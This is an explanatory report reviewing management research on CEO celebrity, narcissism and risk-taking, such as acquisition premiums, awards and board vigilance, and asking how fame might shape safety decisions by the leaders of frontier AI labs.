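# Does public celebrity make AI lab leaders take bigger safety risks?

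## What CEO celebrity is and how it could affect AI safety decisions

CEO celebrity is wide public attention to a chief executive, combined with a mostly positive emotional response. Management researchers have studied it for more than two decades, mainly to learn whether favourable coverage makes executives bolder and boards slower to correct them. The same question now applies to frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few famous people run these labs, and their decisions carry safety risk, which is the chance that a choice about training, using or releasing a model causes serious harm, much of it to people outside the company.

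Praise seems to make some executives take more risks under some conditions, but no published study appears to have tested whether it does so in decisions about AI safety. Among restaurant companies, *Restaurant celebrity chief executive officer and risk-taking* (2025) found no significant effect of celebrity overall, though famous executives took more risk if they came from outside the firm or if their firms franchised heavily. AI labs are very different from restaurant companies, so judging whether fame would have similar effects there requires an account of how it influences decisions.

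### Celebrity and its neighbours

The standard definition of celebrity comes from *Celebrity Firms* (Rindova, Pollock and Hayward, 2006), which is about companies but draws on earlier work about individuals. Under this definition, celebrity is a relationship between a person and an audience, and it requires both large-scale attention and positive emotion. Whether a lab leader is a celebrity therefore depends on which audience is being considered.

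Reputation is a less emotional judgement than celebrity and is based on a track record, such as a regulator's belief that a certain lab tests its models properly. Status comes from association with prominent partners, backers and institutions. A leader can have plenty of both and remain unknown to the public. *Celebrity and Infamy?* (Zavyalova, Pfarrer and Reger, 2017) reports from earlier research that organisations rarely have high celebrity and high reputation at the same time. Celebrity, reputation and status are harder to separate when measured than when defined, since a magazine award might reflect any of them. *Which of these things are not like the others?* (Pollock, Lashley and colleagues, 2019) reviews how well existing measures distinguish such concepts.

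Formal power is the right to decide, whether it comes from chairing the board, holding voting shares or having the authority to approve a release. A leader keeps that right through a month of bad press but may lose their celebrity.

Narcissism is an inflated self-view that needs constant reinforcement, and researchers treat it as a trait everyone has to some degree. Of these traits, it is the easiest to confuse with celebrity. Fortune (2024) described a study of board meeting transcripts from 88 public firms with 197 chief executives. The researchers scored narcissism by how prominently an executive's name and photograph appeared in press releases and annual reports, and by the gap between that executive's pay and the next-highest. High scorers steered board discussions of risk towards a positive tone, especially when they also chaired the board. But Lovelace, Bundy and colleagues, in research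 they summarised for the LSE Business Review, found that self-promotion in press releases also helps make executives famous. So if famous executives are found to take more risk, narcissism could be the cause of both the fame and the risk-taking.

Infamy combines wide attention with a mostly negative response. Rindova and her co-authors left it out of their analysis because positive and negative emotions affect people differently, so infamy is not simply the opposite of celebrity. Zavyalova and her co-authors argue that the same news stories can make an organisation a celebrity to some people and infamous to others, because those audiences hold different values. In *The media's construction of CEO infamy*, Gunther and Grandy (2009) sorted press coverage of 12 infamous chief executives into eight categories of image.

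### The leaders and their decisions

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, draw much of the attention in AI. Public feeling about them is mixed and changes quickly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's man of the moment*, called Amodei the face of AI in America and described a few days in September 2026 in which a hostile memo about him circulated in the White House, *Saturday Night Live* mocked him and President Trump invited him to dinner. A month earlier, Tangermann (2026), in *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman*, had described Altman as "public enemy number one" in the dispute over data centers. Both men have the attention that celebrity requires, but whether they also have the warmth it requires depends on the audience.

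AI lab leaders affect safety mainly by deciding whether to train a more capable model, whether to pause, what safeguards to require, when to release a model, and how much staff time and computing power safety work gets.

Release is the most visible of these decisions. A version of Anthropic's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the final say on deployment to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for reducing catastrophic risk. But by the time they decide, earlier choices that few outsiders hear about have already settled much of the risk. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. The earlier ones it lists include which evaluations the lab ran and which incidents it classed as minor.

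Pausing is different because it involves rivals. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the industry must improve frontier capabilities more slowly. Altman agreed, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the direction was right. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that each lab can slow only itself.

Resources are the hardest to judge from outside. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier AI companies neglect the forward-looking research needed to investigate catastrophic risks, but concedes that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on a better product. A leader who cites a large safety budget may be describing work that customers would have demanded anyway.

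### Believing the coverage

*Believing One's Own Press* (2004), by Hayward, Rindova and Pollock, is an early and influential account of how fame changes decisions. It starts with how journalists explain a company's success. The true causes are usually a mix of market conditions, technology, staff and luck. But if the company's moves have been distinctive and consistent, it is simpler to attribute the success to the chief executive, so journalists give that person more credit than the facts support. In later work on companies, the same three researchers collected examples of this habit. Reporters credited Apple with overturning mainframe computing, although the personal computer grew out of a long evolution of ideas, and presented Yahoo! as the first search company to go public, although Excite and Lycos went public earlier.

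Some chief executives come to believe their media coverage and overrate how much their past actions achieved and what they can do in future. This is overconfidence, which means rating one's own ability or chances higher than the evidence warrants. Hayward and his co-authors use the word hubris only when overconfidence leads to bad decisions, especially continuing to do whatever made the executive famous after it has stopped working.

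This mechanism works only if the executive believes the praise. A leader who doesn't treat a flattering profile as evidence about their own judgement should decide much as before. This is one reason to expect the effect in some people and not in others.

Scaling, the practice of improving models by adding data and computing power, is the obvious candidate for undue persistence at an AI lab. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), a summary of Kevin Roose's book on the lab leaders, describes Altman as having an "unshakable belief" in it. Scaling has worked very well so far, so persisting with it has not been a mistake. But a leader could also become overconfident about safety. If serious accidents are rare, a careless lab and a careful one can both go for years without a disaster, so a clean record is weak evidence that a lab is careful. If the press credits the record to the leader's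 judgement, and the leader agrees, each uneventful release becomes an unwarranted reason to test the next model a little less.

A serious rival explanation is that bold leaders may become famous because they are bold. Lovelace and his co-authors found that journalists are drawn to chief executives whose companies break with industry practice. Fame and risk-taking would then go together even if fame had no effect on leaders' decisions, so comparing famous executives with obscure ones would not be enough to show that fame causes risk-taking.

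### Playing the part

Hayward's model treats celebrity as a single quality that people have more or less of. Lovelace, Bundy and colleagues (2018), in *The shackles of ceo celebrity*, argue that journalists make executives famous as particular characters, and that the character then limits what the executive can do. They describe four characters: the creator, who builds a company or a product; the transformer, who sees trouble coming and changes a healthy firm before it arrives; the rebel, who defies industry conventions; and the savior, who rescues a failing firm.

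*The Problem with Famous CEOs, According to Management Research* (Littlefield, 2018) describes how the authors think fame changes an executive's behaviour. Praise raises the executive's confidence, warranted or not. The executive also feels pressure to keep acting in character, and a growing sense of authority leads to quicker decisions that rely on habit. As a result, they expect executives to persist with the behaviour that made them famous and to exaggerate it. In *CEO fame is not always good news, ASU research finds* (ASU Now), Bundy gives the example of Travis Kalanick, whose unrestrained methods brought Uber investors and attention, and who later lost the top job after reports of a troubled culture there.

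Audiences help keep the executive from changing. Pollock, another co-author, told Butcher of the Academy of Management that a creator who starts to act like a reformer is penalized, because people want to see their heroes keep doing the same things. How strongly all this applies depends on how intense the role is, how narcissistic the executive is, and how fast the fame came and how long it has lasted. The damage comes when the executive fails to adapt to new circumstances. AI changes quickly, so on this account a rigid leader would be a larger liability there than in most industries.

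One weakness of the theory is that it can be unclear which role a leader fits. Littlefield uses Musk as an example of a rebel, while ASU Now lists him as a creator. The authors treat Steve Jobs as a rare case of an executive who played more than one role. If a leader can hold two roles at once, almost any later behaviour will fit one of them, so the theory can't predict what the leader will do. An assessor applying it to a lab leader would have to choose the role from early coverage, before looking at the leader's decisions.

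At an AI lab, a CEO cast as a creator may be praised mainly for new models, so a pause could look like a failure of nerve. Altman's press persona, which VandeHei summarises as the seller who wants the biggest and fastest, is close to this role. But VandeHei casts Hassabis as another kind of creator, the scientist, who had expected researchers to develop AI in a laboratory and show it to the public only once they had solved the big problems. An audience that admired him for that would probably forgive a delay.

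A rebel CEO's effect on safety depends on which conventions they break. Defying a safety practice raises risk. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) makes roughly this charge against xAI, arguing that the company substitutes political positioning for technical safety work and that Musk signed a public letter calling for a pause, then founded a competing lab. This is an interpretation of events and doesn't prove motive. When every lab is racing, a rebel CEO might equally defy convention by stopping.

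Transformers win praise for acting on problems that others have missed, and their role seems the most favorable of the four to safety work. A savior at a lab that had fallen behind would instead be tempted to catch up quickly and cut any work that does not ship. After a serious accident, however, the savior role might call for discipline and a halt.

None of the four quite fits a leader who is famous for being worried. VandeHei calls Amodei the survivalist, and Berkowitz reports that his plain talk about disaster has won him both admirers and critics. A reputation for caution should discourage a reckless release, which would destroy what people admire. But the same role can also justify speed. VandeHei says Amodei believes he must get there before the reckless do, and Berkowitz notes the frustration of allies who hear him call for a slowdown while promoting the idea that he and Anthropic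 are the best equipped to lead. A leader can sincerely hold both views. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) describes the same tension across the industry.

The larger difficulty is that lab leaders known for caution are rewarded for caution people can see. *Generating Press, Bold Ideas, and Stubbornness* (2016), a theoretical paper, proposes that celebrity executives become rigid in strategy and also fixate on corporate social responsibility. By analogy, such a leader might give more and graver warnings, because the audience expects them, without requiring any more safety tests. A delayed release is better evidence of caution than a warning because it can cost the lab much more money.

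### Five routes from fame to a safety decision

Together with research on boards and executives' time, these theories suggest five ways celebrity could influence safety decisions. They do not all affect risk-taking in the same direction.

Hayward describes the confidence route, in which a leader who believes the praise trusts their own judgement over the test results and persists with a plan that has worked before. This raises risk. It can affect even a cautious leader, who may come to overrate the lab's safeguards or the argument that they should be the one to build the technology.

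A famous leader's desire to protect their image could reduce some safety risks and increase others. Bundy told ASU Now that people who receive more deference are also punished more harshly when they disappoint, and Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes larger and longer-lasting damage to reputation when a celebrity executive's conduct contradicts their image. Fear of that damage should discourage a release that might go wrong in public, but it also gives a leader a motive to class an incident as minor or keep quiet about it. Leaders would therefore probably take less risk where people are watching and more where they are not.

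Pressure to stay in role can push a CEO toward more or less risk, depending on what their audience wants. It pushes a creator whose audience wants the next model toward more risk, and a leader whose audience wants restraint toward less, at least in the decisions that audience can see.

Celebrity can give chief executives more power over their boards. According to Lovelace and his co-authors, celebrity protects chief executives from dismissal, and the Hong Kong textbook describes a "benefit of the doubt" that shields famous executives from quick sanctions. Both would lower board vigilance, meaning how able and willing a board is to question, overrule or remove the chief executive. That raises risk when the leader is more willing to gamble than the directors are. If directors or investors want speed and the leader does not, the same protection could let the leader hold a model back.

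Distraction is the least dramatic of the five. Lovelace and his co-authors raise it mainly for executives who attract coverage because they are demographically unusual among company leaders, but every executive has limited time. Interviews, hearings and dinners leave less time for reading evaluation reports, and if a framework gives the chief executive the final decision on release, an unread report is a safety problem. Distraction probably increases safety risk slightly. It could reduce the risk if the decision passes to a safety officer with the time to read the report and the authority to refuse release.

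## What studies find about press praise and risky corporate decisions

A famous executive may grow overconfident, guard their image or feel bound to a role, and these pressures may conflict. Most research on which of them prevails looks at company takeovers. A buyer almost always has to pay more than a company's market price before the bid, and the extra amount is called the acquisition premium. If investors value a company at $1 billion and the buyer pays $1.3 billion, the premium is 30%. The buyer recovers the extra $300 million only if the company becomes worth more under its ownership, so a chief executive who agrees to a large premium is betting shareholders' money on running the business better than its present managers do.

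Takeover premiums are useful to researchers because each one is a single number, the chief executive is closely involved in setting it, and the previous year's newspapers show how the press was treating that person. But they are an imperfect measure of risk. A high premium may reflect a competing bidder or real savings from merging two businesses. Samples of takeovers also include only executives who went through with one, so they would miss any leaders whom fame made too careful to bid.

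### Good press and higher prices

Hayward and Hambrick (1997) studied 106 large acquisitions using three signs of what they called hubris in the buyer's chief executive: the buyer's recent performance, recent media praise for the chief executive, and "self-importance", meaning the chief executive's cash pay divided by that of the next-best-paid executive. All three were associated with higher premiums. Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011), in *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking*, give the size of the link with praise. On average, each highly favourable article about the chief executive before the deal went with a 4.8 percent increase in the premium. If that means 4.8 percent of the premium, one article goes with a rise from 40% to about 42%, which adds $19 million to the price of a company worth $1 billion. If it means percentage points, the rise is to about 45%, which adds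 $48 million.

The signs of hubris were more strongly linked to the premium where boards were less vigilant. Hayward and Hambrick judged vigilance by whether the chief executive also chaired the board and by how many seats insiders held. The reasoning is that a manager who sits on the board and questions the price is questioning their own boss. The board-transcript study that Fortune described suggests that a chief executive can gain from such a board, because the positive tone let narcissistic executives put more resources into risky strategies.

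In these 106 deals, the buyers' shareholders lost money on average after the acquisition, and they lost more where the signs of hubris and the premium were greater. A bold buyer who pays a high price may have seen something that the market missed, but that wasn't usually the case here.

The 1997 study's main weakness is that it didn't measure hubris itself. Good recent performance gives an executive more money to spend and some real grounds for confidence. A wide pay gap may reflect vanity, bargaining power or a weak deputy. Chatterjee and Hambrick object that the study treated performance, praise and self-importance as equivalent and averaged them into an index, although the first two come from outside the executive and self-importance is part of their personality. This problem is common in the field, and *The dark and bright sides of hubris* examines the different things researchers have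 measured under that word. The 1997 study also can't rule out that executives won the praise because they were already bold.

### Which executives respond to praise

Chatterjee and Hambrick tried to separate these factors. They studied how executives respond to "capability cues", which are signals that a person might reasonably take as evidence of their current ability, such as a good year for the share price or a flattering profile. They did not use the words "overconfidence" and "hubris" because, they argue, an observer can call someone's confidence excessive only by knowing the odds of the particular decision, and nobody knows the odds that a given acquisition will work. A cue need not have much to do with the decision at hand. They give the example of a professor who wins a research award and then feels more capable in many other parts of life.

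They expected narcissistic executives to focus less than others on financial results, because narcissists think well of themselves whatever the results, and more on praise, because they crave it.

Few chief executives will take a personality test, so the researchers inferred narcissism from an index of photographs, press releases and relative pay, similar to the one in the board-transcript study. When they developed the index some years earlier, they asked securities analysts to rate the narcissism of 40 chief executives. Their ratings correlated with the index at 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

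In these samples, the narcissism index, which is built on photographs and press releases, had little correlation with media praise (0.11 among computer-industry executives and about zero among acquirers). So the index wasn't just measuring fame, and narcissism can't explain much of the link between praise and risk-taking here.

To measure praise, two people separately rated articles that judged the chief executive, drawn from nine newspapers and four business magazines. An unequivocally favourable article scored 2, a mostly positive one 1, a mostly negative one −1 and a very critical one −2. The executive's praise score was the total for the year. The researchers also adjusted for the total number of articles about the firm, since a busy company gets more articles of every kind.

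One study of the computer industry covered 152 chief executives at 134 hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2006. The researchers measured risk by each company's combined spending on research and development, capital equipment and acquisitions, all of which have highly uncertain returns. They measured narcissism in the second and third years of an executive's tenure, praise in a later year, and spending in the year after that.

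Across the whole sample, each extra point of praise was associated with roughly 23% more spending the following year, with a margin of error from about 3% to almost 50%. These percentages are converted from the paper's logarithms, which appear to be base 10. The link was stronger the more narcissistic the executive. By contrast, highly narcissistic executives responded less to financial results than less narcissistic executives, who spent freely after a good year and held back after a bad one.

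The other study covered 131 acquisitions from 2001 to 2008, in industries from healthcare to media. It included only deals where the target's revenue was at least a tenth of the buyer's, so the chief executive would certainly have been involved. The researchers adjusted for competing bidders, the method of payment, how closely the two businesses were related, and the average premium that year.

For a target worth $1 billion, a less narcissistic chief executive with no recent praise would pay a premium of 28%, or $280 million. After one highly favourable article, worth 2 points on the praise scale, the same sort of executive would pay 35%, or $350 million. A highly narcissistic executive would pay almost the same without praise, 29% or $290 million, but 43%, or $430 million, after such an article. One article is therefore associated with an extra $70 million for the less narcissistic executive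 and an extra $140 million for the highly narcissistic one.

These percentages are predictions from a statistical model, not averages for four groups of real executives. Real premiums varied widely, with a mean of 33% and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 31 percentage points, more than twice the 14-point jump. It also wouldn't make sense to extend the line very far, because the model was built on acquirers who got little coverage. Their average praise score was 1.5, less than the score for a single glowing article. The leaders of the big AI labs can attract 20 articles in a week, which at 7 points an article would add an absurd 140 points to the premium.

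The acquisition study also partly replicates the 1997 result. In a later period and a different set of deals, each highly favourable article was associated with a premium about 6 percentage points higher, averaged over all the executives. Hambrick worked on both papers, however, so the replication was not independent.

Several results went against expectations or came to nothing:

- Awards had no significant effect on spending. The researchers suspect they had too few to find one: executives had recently won awards in only 48 of the 542 company-years in the computer sample, and only eight of the acquirers had, so the acquisition study left awards out.
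- Narcissism had no effect by itself in either study.
- Among acquirers, narcissism did not weaken the response to financial results as it had in the computer industry.

When Chatterjee and Hambrick allowed the effect of praise to vary with narcissism in their model, praise on its own was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that recent favourable coverage increased risk-taking only in proportion to narcissism. In a model of this kind, the remaining figure for praise describes only a person at the zero point of the narcissism scale, so its lack of significance doesn't show that praise has no effect on less narcissistic executives. Those in the worked example still paid 7 points more.

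Chatterjee and Hambrick acknowledge that they never measured confidence, although the whole explanation depends on it. This is the largest gap, and the 1997 study left it too. Their data would look much the same if praise had made directors more willing to approve an expensive deal without changing the executive's confidence. The spending study also compares different executives with one another, not just the same executive in different years, so it can't fully rule out that bold people attract good press. Total spending is a crude measure of risk too, because it doesn't distinguish one huge gamble from dozens of small projects, or more of the same strategy from a change of direction.

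Fewer than 2% of the yearly scores in the computer sample were negative, too few for the researchers to study the effects of criticism. They speculate that narcissistic executives might respond to public scorn by taking a dramatic risk to prove their critics wrong. If so, both praise and criticism would increase risk-taking. Nobody can test this with their data, but the question matters for AI leaders because some are now widely disliked.

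### Famous executives who paid less

Cho, Arthurs and colleagues (2016), in *Performance deviations and acquisition premiums*, found that celebrity executives on average paid lower acquisition premiums than other executives did, which a simple confidence theory would not predict. They analysed 392 acquisitions across 45 industries between 1988 and 2000, and treated celebrity as a status that comes with being named a star performer rather than as a count of favourable articles.

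However, celebrity executives paid higher premiums when their company had recently done much better or much worse than its industry. The premiums were larger still when the executive had only recently become a celebrity.

Cho and colleagues explain this by image protection. An award brings an executive pay, influence and deference, and the executive comes to see being a star as part of who they are. In ordinary times, the safest way to keep these is to avoid conspicuous mistakes, such as overpaying for a company. If results turn bad, caution no longer protects the image, which is already slipping, and only something dramatic seems likely to save it. If results are unusually good, both the executive and other people expect a repeat. The pressure is greatest just after the award and fades over the years.

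Confidence alone could explain part of this pattern, since an executive who has just won an award and had an excellent year has good reason to feel confident. But it does not readily explain why celebrity executives pay less than others in normal times, or why they pay more after a bad year, when they should be less confident. Those two results are the main evidence that celebrities act to protect their image. They are also hard to reconcile with Chatterjee and Hambrick's finding that executives in general took less risk after poor results. Perhaps celebrities trying to rescue their reputations behave differently from ordinary executives, but nobody has tested the two explanations against each other on the same deals.

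The evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred motives from prices. A lower premium could mean that a celebrity bargains better, or that the target's owners are glad to sell to a famous buyer. Celebrities may also buy different kinds of companies. The sample ends in 2000, before executives could track their popularity daily on social media.

Based on this study, someone assessing a lab leader would learn more from how new the leader's fame is, and whether the company is doing much better or worse than people expected, than from whether the leader is famous. A leader whose lab has just fallen behind its rivals would be a greater worry than one whose lab is doing about as well as usual.

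### Restaurants and research budgets

An insignificant average effect, like the one in the restaurant study, can result from fame making some executives bolder and others more careful. Cho and colleagues had already found both kinds of behaviour. In *Star CEOs in the Restaurant Industry*, a short digest of the restaurant research, Kim and Lee (2024) advise boards to consider a famous candidate's background and the firm's structure as well as media popularity.

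It is less clear why fame went with more risk among outsiders and at heavily franchised firms. Boards often hire an outsider because they want change, so a famous outsider may be taking more risk on the board's instructions. Franchisees put up much of the cost of new outlets, so the company would lose less if a bold plan failed. Both explanations are guesses. The outsider condition would rule out most of the best-known AI leaders, because Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk all helped to found the labs they became known for running. The franchising condition seems more relevant to AI, because people outside a lab would bear much of the harm from a bad decision, but unlike restaurant franchisees, they would not have chosen to take part.

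The results differ for research spending. *Celebrity CEOs and firm innovation investment* (Shao, Lv and colleagues, 2022) covers companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2020. It counts as a celebrity any chief executive who had ever won a top award from a business outlet such as Forbes China, or a high national or provincial honour such as "Model Worker". About 7% of the observations had a celebrity in charge. The study measures risk by research and development spending as a share of revenue in the following year.

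Firms with celebrity chief executives spent 0.75 percentage points more of their revenue on research than comparable firms. The average firm spent 5.1%, so the difference is about 15% of an average research budget. The difference was nearly the same (0.76 points) when the researchers compared each celebrity's firm with four similar firms without one, and larger (1.08 points) when they measured spending two years ahead instead of one.

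Shao and colleagues think celebrity leaders spend more on research to keep their reputation as visionaries. If so, the effect should grow with the size of the audience, and in the main analysis it did. Having a celebrity leader made almost no difference to research spending at a firm that no securities analyst followed, but at a firm with ten analysts, the difference estimated from the model was about 0.9 points. The evidence that an audience drives the spending is fragile, though, because in the sample of matched firms, celebrity leaders were associated with higher spending even where no analysts were watching, and the additional effect of analysts was only weakly significant.

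The estimated effect is 0.77 points in private firms and 0.69 in state-owned firms, and the gap is much smaller than its margin of error. These estimates don't support the paper's further claim that the effect is stronger in private firms than in state-owned ones, where officials constrain the chief executive.

The paper also reports its data inconsistently. The text gives a final sample of 10,677 company-years, while the results tables use 13,546. The researchers write that they trimmed extreme values, yet the tables include a firm that spent more than five times its revenue on research. To address the possibility that innovative firms attract celebrity chief executives, they used advertising spending as an indirect source of variation in fame. This assumes that advertising affects research budgets only by making the chief executive better known, but a company with money to spare may well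 spend more on both advertising and research.

Even if the result is sound, it concerns spending on research, not what the research produces. Pham, Merkoulova and Veld, in *Award-winning CEOs and corporate innovation*, looked at patents and their citations. They compared award-winning chief executives with non-winners who had looked equally likely to win, so that the award was the main difference between them. Firms whose chief executives had won media awards produced no more innovation than their matches, while those whose chief executives had won non-media awards produced more in the second and third years after the award.

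That contrast counts against fame as the cause. If publicity made executives bolder innovators, the effect should be clearest among winners of media awards. Perhaps juries outside the media are better at identifying people whose firms are about to innovate. However, the two studies differ in their countries, measures and awards, and celebrity executives may spend more on research without producing more innovation.

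### Rivals of award winners

A chief executive's fame may also affect risk-taking at competing companies. In *Star CEOs*, Cho and Choi (2024) examined firms whose direct competitor's chief executive had just won a prestigious award. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at affected firms with the change at unaffected firms over the same period to remove trends common to both, such as a boom. After the award, the chief executives of these firms took more risk, and the increase was larger at firms that had been doing well.

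They interpret the award as a goal for competitors. On this view, a rival who is already doing well can imagine winning the next one, while a rival in trouble has more pressing concerns.

Ammann, Horsch and Oesch (2016) found that competitors of "superstar" chief executives took more risks and innovated more after an award, and that their operating performance and share prices improved. The share price gains were greater for competitors who had won no award themselves, who were geographically close to the winner, and whose positions were less secure. *Ripple Effects of CEO Awards (2017)* found that winners' competitors made more acquisitions after the award, especially those who had come close to winning, but that investors received these deals less well than the same competitors' deals before the award. It suggests that the losers use acquisitions to raise their own standing at their shareholders'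 expense.

These results are compatible, since a jealous or inspired competitor might both improve the company's products and make a bad acquisition. The measure of risk matters, because the awards would seem to have helped competitors if we looked only at share prices, but harmed them if we looked only at takeovers.

Fear of dismissal, as well as vanity, could lead a chief executive to attempt something impressive. *Getting a sunburn from reflected glory?*, which used data on 857 American companies from 2006 to 2015, shows that boards were more likely to dismiss a chief executive who had won no awards when competitors' chief executives won them. Disappointing earnings made dismissal more likely still.

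A handful of labs compete at the frontier of AI, and their leaders watch one another closely. If the pattern in the corporate studies holds among them, one leader's fame could increase safety risk at other labs without changing that leader's own decisions. A study of only the famous leader would miss this effect. The corporate studies can't show whether rivals would respond by releasing models sooner, but they do give a reason not to assess each leader alone.

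### Meta-analyses and recent work

No one appears to have combined the studies of celebrity and risk-taking in a meta-analysis, and they may be too few and too different for an overall estimate to mean much. The large meta-analyses are about overconfidence. Burkhard, Sirén and colleagues (2022), in *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained*, drew on 199 studies to examine how overconfidence relates to strategic risk-taking and company performance. Miao, Coombs and colleagues (2025), in *CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, found that companies with overconfident chief executives performed better, and that this relationship was stronger in more assertive and less collectivist cultures.

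This finding counts against the assumption that an inflated ego is bad for business. It doesn't show that overconfidence causes success, since success can make people overconfident. It also doesn't show who bears the losses when a gamble fails. A company may do well on average from bold decisions that would be unacceptable if the public bore the losses. Still, the finding means that boldness alone isn't evidence of bad judgement, and that shareholders may have good reason to tolerate it.

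*The burden of reputation* looks at how companies account for bad news. Cautious accounting requires stronger proof to record a gain than a loss, so bad news reaches the books sooner. After a chief executive won a prestigious media award, the company's accounting became less cautious compared with companies whose chief executives had won nothing. The researchers attribute the change partly to market pressure and partly to the executive's taste for risk, and they found it more clearly where the executive had more say over accounting policy.

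This may be the corporate result closest to a safety decision. A lab has to decide how much evidence it needs before treating a worrying test result as a problem, just as a company has to decide when to record a probable loss. Outsiders rarely see either judgement. The analogy is limited because company accounts have auditors and settled rules, and most safety evaluations don't.

*High-profile leadership (2025)* examines how celebrity relates to companies' cash reserves, using non-financial S&P 500 firms from 2005 to 2020. Its index of celebrity combines media presence with the executive's tenure, whether the executive came from inside or outside the firm, and performance relative to the industry. This is a questionable measure of fame because it can't isolate the effect of attention from the effects of the other factors. The restaurant study found that an executive's origin changes the effect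 of celebrity, and Cho and colleagues found that performance does too.

These studies probably disagree in part because they measure praise differently. Both studies that counted favourable articles found more risk, while those that used awards found lower premiums, higher research spending or no effect, depending on the setting. Articles and awards may well affect people differently, because an award is not only new praise but also something its holder can lose. No later study appears to have repeated Chatterjee and Hambrick's test of praise and narcissism on a new sample of acquisitions, so the most striking figures in the field still come from just 131 deals.

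| Study | Praise and risk measures | Direction and size | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayward and Hambrick | Favourable articles; acquisition premium | Higher, by 4.8 percent per highly favourable article | Signs of hubris had a stronger link with premiums under less vigilant boards |
| Chatterjee and Hambrick, computer firms | Favourable articles and awards; spending on research, equipment and acquisitions | Higher after articles, by roughly 23% per point of praise; no significant effect of awards | Stronger among narcissistic executives |
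| Chatterjee and Hambrick, acquirers | Favourable articles; acquisition premium | Higher: 28% to 35% among less narcissistic executives, 29% to 43% among highly narcissistic ones | Narcissism made no difference without praise |
| Cho and colleagues | Celebrity status; acquisition premium | Lower on average | Higher after unusually good or bad results, above all soon after the executive became famous |
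| Kim and Lee | Celebrity; risk-taking by restaurant firms | No significant overall effect | More risk with outsiders and heavy franchising |
| Shao and colleagues | Awards and state honours; research spending as a share of revenue | Higher, by 0.75 points on an average of 5.1% | Stronger where more analysts followed the firm, though less clearly in matched firms |
| Pham and colleagues | Media awards; patents and citations | No significant difference | Awards from outside the media went with more innovation in years two and three |
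| *The burden of reputation* | Media awards; caution in accounting | Less cautious | Clearer where the executive had more discretion |
| Cho and Choi | A competitor's award; risk-taking | Higher among the winner's rivals | Stronger where the rival was performing well |
| Ammann and colleagues | A competitor's award; risk-taking and innovation | Higher among the winner's rivals | Share price gains were larger for rivals without an award |
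| *Ripple Effects of CEO Awards* | A competitor's award; acquisitions | More acquisition activity, with a poorer reception from investors | Strongest among those who nearly won |

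## What happens to performance and board oversight after a CEO becomes a star

In *Superstar CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2008) examined how companies performed after their chief executives won major national awards, and whether anyone could keep those executives in check. They found that over the next three years, the companies' results got worse while the winners' pay rose.

### Why winners would decline anyway

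The awards date from 1975 to 2002 and come from ten sources, mainly Business Week and Financial World. Business Week's later lists named 25 best managers a year. Most of the comparisons use 264 awards from 1992 onwards, when detailed data on executives' pay begin.

Winners already ran larger companies with higher returns before they won. The typical winner's company was worth about 13 times as much as the typical non-winner's. Over the two years that ended 12 months before the award, winners' shares returned 114% on average, compared with 60% for non-winners' shares. Some of that success was probably luck, which tends not to last, with or without a magazine award.

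We should expect some decline in company performance after a CEO wins an award, even if the award has no effect, because awards based on results partly reward luck. Statisticians call this reversion to the mean. Suppose that 1,000 CEOs are equally able, and that a coin toss each year decides whether each one's company earns 20% or nothing. About 125 of them will have three good years in a row, and a magazine that judges by results will pick its winners from that group. In the fourth year about half of the 125 will earn 20% and the rest nothing, so the group's average will drop from 20% to the long-run average of 10% without any change in the CEOs' behavior. Real CEOs do differ in ability, so real winners should fall only part of the way back to the overall average.

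Now suppose the magazine has space for only 25 winners. The other 100 had equally good records but won nothing. Their average should also drop to 10% as their luck fades. If the winners' average drops to 6%, fading luck can account for 10 of the 14 points they lost, but not for the other 4. Pham and colleagues used this method, called a matched comparison, to study patents.

### Share prices and profits after the award

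Malmendier and Tate estimated every chief executive's chance of winning each award from the company's size, share returns, valuation and industry, and from the executive's age, sex and years in the job. They then paired each winner with the non-winner whose estimated chance was closest. This method suits awards because the judges, like the researchers, have to rely on public information. On 15 measures not used in the matching, including profits and pay, winners did not differ significantly from their matches, although they differed from non-winners in general on 11 of them.

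Over the next three years, winners' shares fell 61% short of expectations and their matches' shares fell 35% short, a gap of about 26 percentage points. More than half of the winners' shortfall therefore also occurred at companies whose executives had won nothing. The gap shrank to 15 points when the researchers matched on the characteristics themselves instead of on the estimated chance of winning. A hypothetical portfolio that bought winners' shares and bet against their matches' would have lost roughly 18%.

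The lower figures are probably more accurate. The "expectations" are forecasts based on each company's previous three years, when many winners' shares were rising rapidly, so a company whose shares simply went back to keeping pace with the market would show a large shortfall. Winners' shares had also risen faster than their matches' for part of that period, which made the winners' forecasts harder to meet. The portfolio calculation doesn't use these forecasts.

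The evidence on profits is weaker. Return on assets, which is profit as a share of everything a company owns, fell by 4 percentage points among winners and by 1.7 among their matches, but the difference was not statistically significant. Malmendier and Tate think their sample was too small to detect it. Another possibility is that enthusiasm for a star led investors to overpay for the shares, so the price could then fall even if the star ran the company as well as before.

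### Pay, books and suspiciously exact earnings

In the year of the award, winners' total pay rose by an average of $7.8 million, or 44%, while their matches' pay did not change significantly. The extra pay came as shares and options, not cash. Malmendier and Tate doubt that directors tied more of the pay to the share price because they saw that a star needed stronger incentives, since the companies then did worse and the directors did not cut cash pay in exchange.

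Winners also spent more time on activities outside their companies. Chief executives published about one book for every 270 years in the job, but the rate was nearly twice as high for those with a past award and more than three times as high for those with three or more. About 6.8% of winners sat on at least five outside boards, against 3.2% of non-winners. Winners also had slightly lower golf handicaps, which suggests they played more. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on share prices, because books and multiple board seats are too rare for a matched comparison and most of the results did not hold up under a stricter margin of error. Publishers and nominating committees also seek out famous people, so winners may have wanted these opportunities all along and received more offers once they were well known.

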